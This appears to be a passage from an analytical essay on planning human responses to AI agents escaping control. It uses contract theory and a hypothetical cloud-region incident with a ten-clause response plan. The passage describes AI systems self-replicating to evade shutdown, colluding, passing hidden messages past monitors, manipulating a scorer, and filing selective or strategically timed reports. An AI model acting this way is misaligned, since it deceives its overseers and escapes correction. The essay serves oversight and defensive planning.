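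For an AI emergency, the equivalents could include spare computers that no agent can reach and people who have practiced disconnecting a data center. These resources deteriorate if nobody maintains them, and budgets for unused equipment are easy to cut. They can also be dangerous. For example, a password that opens every system would help in nearly any emergency, but an intruder could use it too.

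### Can a contract leave the event blank?

Hart's work starts from the idea that people can't write contracts about events they can't describe. Maskin and Tirole (1999) dispute this in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argue that people ultimately care about what they would gain or lose from an event. A contract can therefore specify those gains and losses and leave the physical details blank until the event has happened.

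In the simplest example, a buyer will need one unit of some good, but nobody knows yet which good. The right one will be worth v to the buyer, and any other will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller choose a good later, and the buyer then either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller therefore has good reason to choose the right one, and the two can divide the gain with a payment at the start.

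Usually only the parties know what each option is worth to them, so the contract needs a way to expose lies. Suppose two companies share a data center. After a failure nobody foresaw, the first claims that keeping one hall running is worth $10 million to it, but the second suspects that the true value is $6 million. The contract lets the second company challenge the claim. The first then pays a large fine and must choose between the hall and $8 million in cash. If it takes the cash, it shows that the hall is worth less than it claimed. If it takes the hall, its claim stands and the second company pays twice the fine. Both companies can work this out beforehand, so in theory neither lies and nobody pays a fine.

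The proof requires several strong assumptions. Before the event, both parties must be able to forecast their possible gains and losses and agree on the probabilities. Afterwards, both must know what happened, and a court must be able to check whether a proposed action is possible. The result also fails when the contract needs evidence that affects neither party's payoff. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose product comes out blue after honest work and red after shirking. Nobody cares about the color, but a contract that paid only for blue products would strongly encourage honest work. If nobody foresees the colors, the parties can't recover that information later. An emergency plan therefore has to specify which records an operator must keep, since a log that shows who caused the failure may not affect what anyone gains or loses from the next step.

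Most of the dispute is about renegotiation. When a challenge fails, the fine goes to a third party, so the companies would rather cancel the contract and share the money. If they expect to do that, the threat of a fine no longer deters lying. Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could prevent this, for instance by letting either side collect a large penalty for revealing a secret second contract. They also show that a fine of random size can work if the parties dislike risk, and Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, restates the result for such parties. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answer with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation.

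Small mistakes can also undermine the scheme. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, find that a leading mechanism of this type stops producing truthful answers when the parties have even slightly different information about what happened. They suggest that alternatives outside the contract can help, such as those from owning an asset, which brings the argument back to residual control. A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), responds that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, so a narrower class of mistakes is more realistic.

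The experiments raise more practical doubts. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), buyers reported the value of a good and sellers could challenge the report. A challenged buyer paid a fine and received a counter-offer that was worth accepting only if the report had been too low. Buyers often understated the value slightly, and sellers often let this pass. When sellers challenged, buyers rejected 80% of the counter-offers, although those who had lied would have earned more by accepting. After a rejection, the seller also paid a fine and no trade took place. The researchers think buyers were mostly retaliating.

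They tried two redesigns, one with a stronger incentive to tell the truth and one with lower fines. When buyers and sellers could opt out, only 35% and 36% of pairs kept these versions. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2015) describes another experiment, in which a similar mechanism often failed to produce truthful reports even when both sides had perfect information. But *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports that a new design that allows for retaliation achieved high rates of honesty. The earlier failures therefore seem to be a problem with particular designs rather than a reason to give up on the idea.

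For emergency planning, Maskin and Tirole's argument supports agreeing in advance on how to share gains and losses. Claims and challenges would take too long during a fast emergency, but they could determine who owes what afterwards. A data center owner who knew that an arbitrator would later award compensation for losses would have less reason to resist a shutdown. This works less well for the worst emergencies, because a fine means little to a company that may not survive. Hart's argument supports choosing the decision-maker carefully, because that person will decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. The two approaches are compatible, but neither specifies what should trigger a response.

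Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, discusses patents, which are a rule set in advance for inventions that nobody can yet describe. A government that awarded prizes instead would have to specify in advance what makes an invention valuable, or trust a judge to value each one later. A patent gives every inventor the same temporary monopoly, and the invention's value determines how much the inventor earns from it. Tirole adds that someone still has to define how much each patent covers.

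### When the same action is right for every cause

An emergency rule can cover unforeseen events if the right action is the same whatever the cause. Similarly, patent law can cover unknown inventions because the same rules apply to all of them.

A pre-authorized action doesn't have to be perfect for every cause. Suppose that finding the cause would take an hour, that the delay would add $2 million in damage, and that acting on the wrong assumption would do $10 million of harm. Acting immediately is better if the chance of being wrong is below 20%. Nobody can calculate that chance for causes nobody has thought of, but drafters can write down why they expect the action to work and check whether their reason depends on the cause.

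| Action | Why it should work | Does the reason depend on the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Put water on overheating reactor fuel | Water carries heat away | No |
| Close an AI agent's outside connection | Files can't leave without a connection | No, if it has only one |
| Disconnect customers when grid frequency falls | Demand exceeds supply | Partly; it can make high voltage worse |
| Strike back at the computers an attack came from | Their owner ordered the attack | Yes |

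When the reason for an action depends partly on what caused the event, the drafters can add a measurement that rules out the dangerous case, such as a voltage check before disconnecting anyone from the grid. When the reason depends entirely on the cause, they should leave the action to a named person and give that person a purpose and the means to act.

People who draft a rule tend to overlook its exceptions, so someone else should spend a few days trying to think of a cause of the emergency that would make the pre-authorized action harmful. Before the Iberian blackout, that person might have asked what load shedding would do when the voltage was too high.

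## Drafting a response for an opening among competing AI systems

The right response to an opening usually depends on what caused it, because people have to decide whose weakness to exploit and whose word to trust. To find out how much they can still decide in advance, they can draft a response for one case, then change the case and see which clauses fail.

### Four kinds of opening

Writers on multipolar AI mostly discuss contests between AI systems as dangers or as a way to make the systems check each other. Their work also suggests four ways people might regain some control.

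| Opening | What people could gain | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| One system exposes another | The location of copies nobody knew about | The exposed system moves |
| Two systems block each other | Machines that neither can hold | One wins, or they come to terms |
| One system loses computing power | Time in which it can do less | It finds other computers |
| One system offers a bargain | Information or help | A rival makes it a better offer |

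Exposure is valuable because people have to find a system before they can shut it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes finding the hardware among the measures for an emergency shutdown, for example by tracing a system's internet address. Shutting a system down is technically fairly simple if all its copies are in data centers, but may not be feasible if they have spread to personal computers. So a tip about a system's location is much more useful before the system spreads.

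A system might lose computing power because a rival attacked it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues mention that one AI system might coerce another by hacking it to limit its resources. People would benefit only if they could keep the weakened system from renting more computing power. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and websites where people hire freelancers.

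A bargain requires each side to believe the other's promises. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system might be able to commit itself to erasing private information, which a person can't reliably do. But the same ability would let the system commit itself to threats. On the human side, a government can't easily prove that it will keep its word to an AI system once the danger has passed.

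### Would rivalry give people leverage?

AI systems with different goals may have reasons to betray each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could use this to get reliable answers from systems they don't trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent system, and claims that collusion among AI systems that only answer questions "can readily be avoided". Designers could vary the systems' architectures, training data and goals, and restrict how the systems communicate.

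To see why variety matters, suppose 20 systems could jointly hide something from people, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is about 36%. If all 20 are copies of one model in the same situation, they will probably all make the same choice, which raises that chance to about 95%.

Skeptics reply that very capable systems would notice how much they could gain by cooperating. Different goals don't prevent this unless one system's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two systems that want the same data center should both prefer tossing a coin for it to letting people switch them off. They may not need to exchange messages. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents could in theory read each other's code, and that an agent facing a near copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to reason the same way. But such an alliance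 may last only until one member is strong enough to do without the others, and a weaker member might then prefer to side with people.

The evidence so far comes from much simpler systems. When German gasoline stations began using software to set prices in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other. The stations had different owners, and the programs may have learned this without being told to collude. In a test of hidden messages between language models, GPT-4 got messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, but the more capable one did better, and shared background knowledge also helped.

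One AI system can also attack another that is supposed to check it. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents describing ways to manipulate language models, then had it write movie reviews for the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another model to do the scoring, and never when it expected a human. This would mislead anyone who relied on the score, even though it isn't collusion. A plan for an opening therefore shouldn't depend on an AI system's report alone.

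Rivalry might also harm people whether or not the systems collude. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical future in which companies adopt software to automate their management because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realize that the companies' goals threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The outcome is the same in a variant where the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another where the banks keep up by automating too.

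Critch compares this with a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them. Similarly, shutting down one AI system or company might change little. His account is a story rather than evidence, and a company whose AI system truly served its owners might compete just as hard without harming anyone. But if he is right, people could recover every machine from one rival and soon find another company's agents in its place.

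### A response for a 40-minute opening

Suppose many companies run AI agents on rented computers in the same *cloud region*, a group of data centers in one area. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents under several governing bodies from agents with a locked-down scope. This hypothetical case is the first kind, since no single company directs all the agents in the region.

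Alder and Birch are two of the customers. Birch lost control of some of its AI agents a week ago and can't find them. At 2 a.m. Alder's AI system reports that these agents are spreading through the region. It lists 200 machines and estimates that the agents will have sent complete copies of themselves elsewhere in 40 minutes. Until then, people have a chance to recover the agents and the machines.

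The cloud provider and the national cybersecurity agency agreed on this response months earlier:

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Report | A person or AI system reports unauthorized copying and lists at least 50 machines. |
| 2. Meters | A technician picks ten listed machines at random and reads the traffic counters on their network switches, which no AI system can alter. At least eight show unscheduled traffic. |
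| 3. Record | On clause 1 alone, the provider copies the region's logs and the listed machines' contents to storage that nobody can overwrite. |
| 4. Freeze | On clauses 1 and 2, the provider stops all customers from starting machines, creating accounts or deleting data. Running services continue. |
| 5. Slow | On clauses 1 and 2, the provider cuts every customer's outgoing traffic to a tenth of its usual speed, except for hospitals and emergency services on an agreed list. |
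| 6. Isolate | The provider disconnects the listed machines, but only after a new decision. |
| 7. Authority | The provider's duty manager orders clauses 4 and 5, or a deputy does so after two minutes without an answer. Only the agency's duty officer may order clause 6. No customer and no AI system may give or cancel an order. |
| 8. Limits | The response covers this region only. Nobody destroys data or gives one customer's AI system access to another's machines. |
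| 9. Expiry | Clauses 4 and 5 lapse two hours after they take effect. The duty officer may extend them once, by up to 24 hours, by signing in person. |
| 10. Resume | The agency holds isolated machines until an outside examiner has cleaned them. They return in groups of 20, and each group must show normal traffic for a day before the next returns. |

The steps run from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

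| Minute | Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder's system sends the report | |
| 1 | Recording starts; the technician begins checking | Delete the copies |
| 8 | The duty manager orders the freeze and the slowdown | Lift both; customers have lost some time |
| 10 | Both take effect | |
| 12 | The duty manager telephones the duty officer, Alder and Birch | |
| 30 | Last moment to order isolation | Reconnect the machines; some work may be lost |
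| 35 | Isolation is complete | |
| 40 | Estimated end of the opening | |

Clause 2 uses meters because software is easier to fool. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to monitoring computers at the data center level, but give software-based monitoring their lowest rating for readiness. For the records in clause 3, Tomašev and colleagues describe a log in which each entry is mathematically linked to earlier ones, so that later changes can be detected. The freeze has a precedent in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which suggests that regulators could require pauses in interactions between AI systems when their behavior crosses a threshold.

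Clause 8 bans the use of "countermeasure AI", which Gruetzemacher lists among his mildest responses to a hostile AI system. In this scenario, the system most willing to help would be Alder's, and helping would give it access to a competitor's machines. Clause 10 is based on Gruetzemacher's warning that a contained system may leave dormant copies that restart once people relax.

### The draft under the two tests

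The time test gives these results, in minutes:

| Step | Freeze and slow | Isolate | Freeze and slow without advance permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Decision | 0 | 22 | 90 |
| Execution | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 35 | 100 |

Without advance permission, the provider's executives and lawyers would still be discussing the freeze an hour after the opening closed. Advance permission allows the slowdown, which also makes the opening longer. At minute 10 the agents still need 30 minutes of copying at full speed. At a tenth of that speed, the copying would take 300 minutes, so the opening would last until minute 310. If nobody isolates the machines or extends the slowdown, the slowdown lapses at minute 130 and the agents finish copying at about minute 148.

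This assumes that an incomplete copy is useless and that outgoing traffic is what limits the agents. The 40 minutes is also only an estimate by Alder's system. If the true figure were nine minutes, the recording would start in time but the freeze and slowdown would not.

To illustrate the error test with invented figures, suppose a false freeze and slowdown costs customers $200,000, and regaining control of the agents is worth $50 million. Freezing and slowing regains control one time in five, so L is $10 million, and these actions are worthwhile if the report has at least a 2% chance of being true. A false isolation costs $20 million because it interrupts so much work. Isolation regains control half the time, so L is $25 million, and it is worthwhile only if the report has at least a 44% chance of being true.

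Suppose also that one report in ten is true, and that the meters confirm 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones.

| Evidence | Chance that the report is true | Freeze and slow? (2%) | Isolate? (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 10% | Yes | No |
| Report and meters | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Report and meters, if half of false reporters can create the right traffic | 17% | Yes | No |

The last row suggests that the less disruptive actions are still worthwhile when someone may be manipulating the evidence, but isolation is not. The same arithmetic would even justify freezing the region on the report alone. But then anyone could halt a competitor's expansion by sending a report, and the freeze stops being worthwhile once false reports outnumber true ones by about 50 to one.

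### Changing the case

First suppose that the report is an honest mistake. Birch's agents are elsewhere, and its staff are moving data to another region without having told the provider. Clause 2 fails, because the meters can show that data is moving but not whether anyone approved the move. A call to Birch might clear this up, but clause 7 doesn't let a customer cancel the freeze, since an agent might imitate Birch's staff. Requiring customers to register large transfers beforehand would prevent most such mistakes. The agents could misuse the register too, so the technician should confirm each entry with a person when the customer makes it.

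A true report can still mislead by leaving things out. Suppose Alder's own agents are also spreading, but its system has listed only Birch's. Clause 1 doesn't prevent this because it lets the reporter choose the list, and clause 6 then removes Alder's competitor while leaving Alder's agents in place. The technician could check some unlisted machines, but if Alder's agents occupy 5% of them, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 60% of the time. A sample of 60 would miss them about 5% of the time, but might take too long to check by hand. A simple program could read every counter in the region, provided no AI system could alter the program.

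A deposit might discourage self-serving reports. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put up assets before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose them if they act maliciously. A similar rule for reports would make false ones expensive. It would do less to prevent true but incomplete reports, and a large deposit could deter the reports people most need.

The draft also works badly for the other kinds of opening:

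| Opening | Clause that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's and Birch's agents lock each other out of shared machines | 2. Meters | Traffic falls instead of rising |
| Birch's agents lose most of their computing power | 8. Limits | They can rent machines in another region, where nothing is frozen |
| Birch's agents offer to reveal Alder's hidden machines if the provider leaves them running | 7. Authority | The duty manager can order a freeze but can't promise anything |

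Drafters could write a separate trigger for each of these. A single trigger for "any unusual behavior" would cover more cases, but customers do unusual things every day, so the response would fire constantly. The bargain is the hardest to prepare for because its terms depend on what the agents offer. The agency could at least decide in advance who may negotiate and what that person may never promise, such as access to another company's machines.

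Finally, suppose nobody recognizes the opening. Alder's system detects Birch's agents but doesn't report them, perhaps because the two systems are colluding. Clause 1 fails, and nothing else happens because every action depends on a report. The dispute over collusion matters here because a plan that relies on one rival to expose another is useless if they cooperate. The provider could keep a continuous record of the region's traffic for a few days at a time. This wouldn't preserve the opening, but investigators could later use the record to learn what one looks like.

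### Keeping an opening open and using it

The draft authorizes recording, freezing and slowing in advance but leaves the decision to isolate to an officer. This reflects a more general proposal that people approve in advance only actions that preserve an opening, and never promise to side with one AI system against another.

The error test supports this, because the three approved actions would do so little harm if taken by mistake that doubtful evidence is enough to justify them. The reason for taking them also depends little on who is telling the truth. A record of the region is useful whether Alder's system or Birch's agents are deceiving people. But people can't sensibly side with Alder's system without judging its motives, which meters can't measure. A standing promise to help whichever system reports first would mostly reward speed.

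However, using an opening doesn't always mean taking sides. A drafter can check whether an order takes sides by asking if it would still make sense were the reporter the one misbehaving. An order to isolate the machines on Alder's list fails this check, while an order to isolate every machine with unscheduled traffic passes because it would also catch Alder's agents.

So the proposal seems too strict. If customers kept spare machines in another region, a false isolation might cost $2 million instead of $20 million. The report would then need only about a 7% chance of being true to justify isolation, which is below the 17% in the case with manipulated meters. The provider could then reasonably authorize isolation in advance, as long as it treated all customers alike.

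One objection is that a freeze may close the opening it is meant to preserve. If Alder's system was about to lock out Birch's agents, the freeze would stop it from creating the accounts it needed. If the two systems were wearing each other down, a pause would let both recover. The freeze also reveals that people have noticed something, so the agents may stop moving and become harder to find. Recording first reduces this last problem because the provider will already have a copy of the listed machines. To address the other two, the drafters would have to let the duty manager skip the freeze, which adds a decision that takes time.

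A freeze can also favor one rival even if it applies to everyone. Suppose Birch's agents double their machines every eight minutes, while Alder's system holds a steady 300. Birch's agents have 200 machines when the report arrives and 400 when the duty manager orders the freeze, so the freeze preserves their lead. If the report and the freeze had both come eight minutes earlier, Birch's agents would have had only 200 machines at the freeze, which would have preserved Alder's lead. A system that chooses when to report therefore has some influence over who benefits. The two-hour expiry limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

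Rivals might also try to take control of the freeze switch. Tomašev and colleagues see this danger in any central system that enforces a market's rules. Requiring two people to operate the switch by hand would make this harder, but would add a delay of perhaps a minute.

Refusing to take sides may also remove the reason for AI systems to expose each other. If Alder's system gains nothing from reporting Birch's agents and loses some of its own traffic to the slowdown, it may do better by not reporting them. Drexler's argument for leverage depends on making collusion unprofitable, so a neutral plan could weaken the rivalry that creates openings.

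People could offer a reward, such as extra computing time, that doesn't give the reporter power over its rival. An outside panel would grant it weeks later, after checking that the report was true and complete. The reporting system would have some reason to doubt the promise, because people gain little by granting the reward once they have regained control. This is the same time inconsistency that led Kydland and Prescott to recommend binding rules. The agency could set the reward aside beforehand and give the panel, rather than the government, the power to release it. Promptly rewarding reports of minor incidents would also give AI systems some evidence that people keep such promises.
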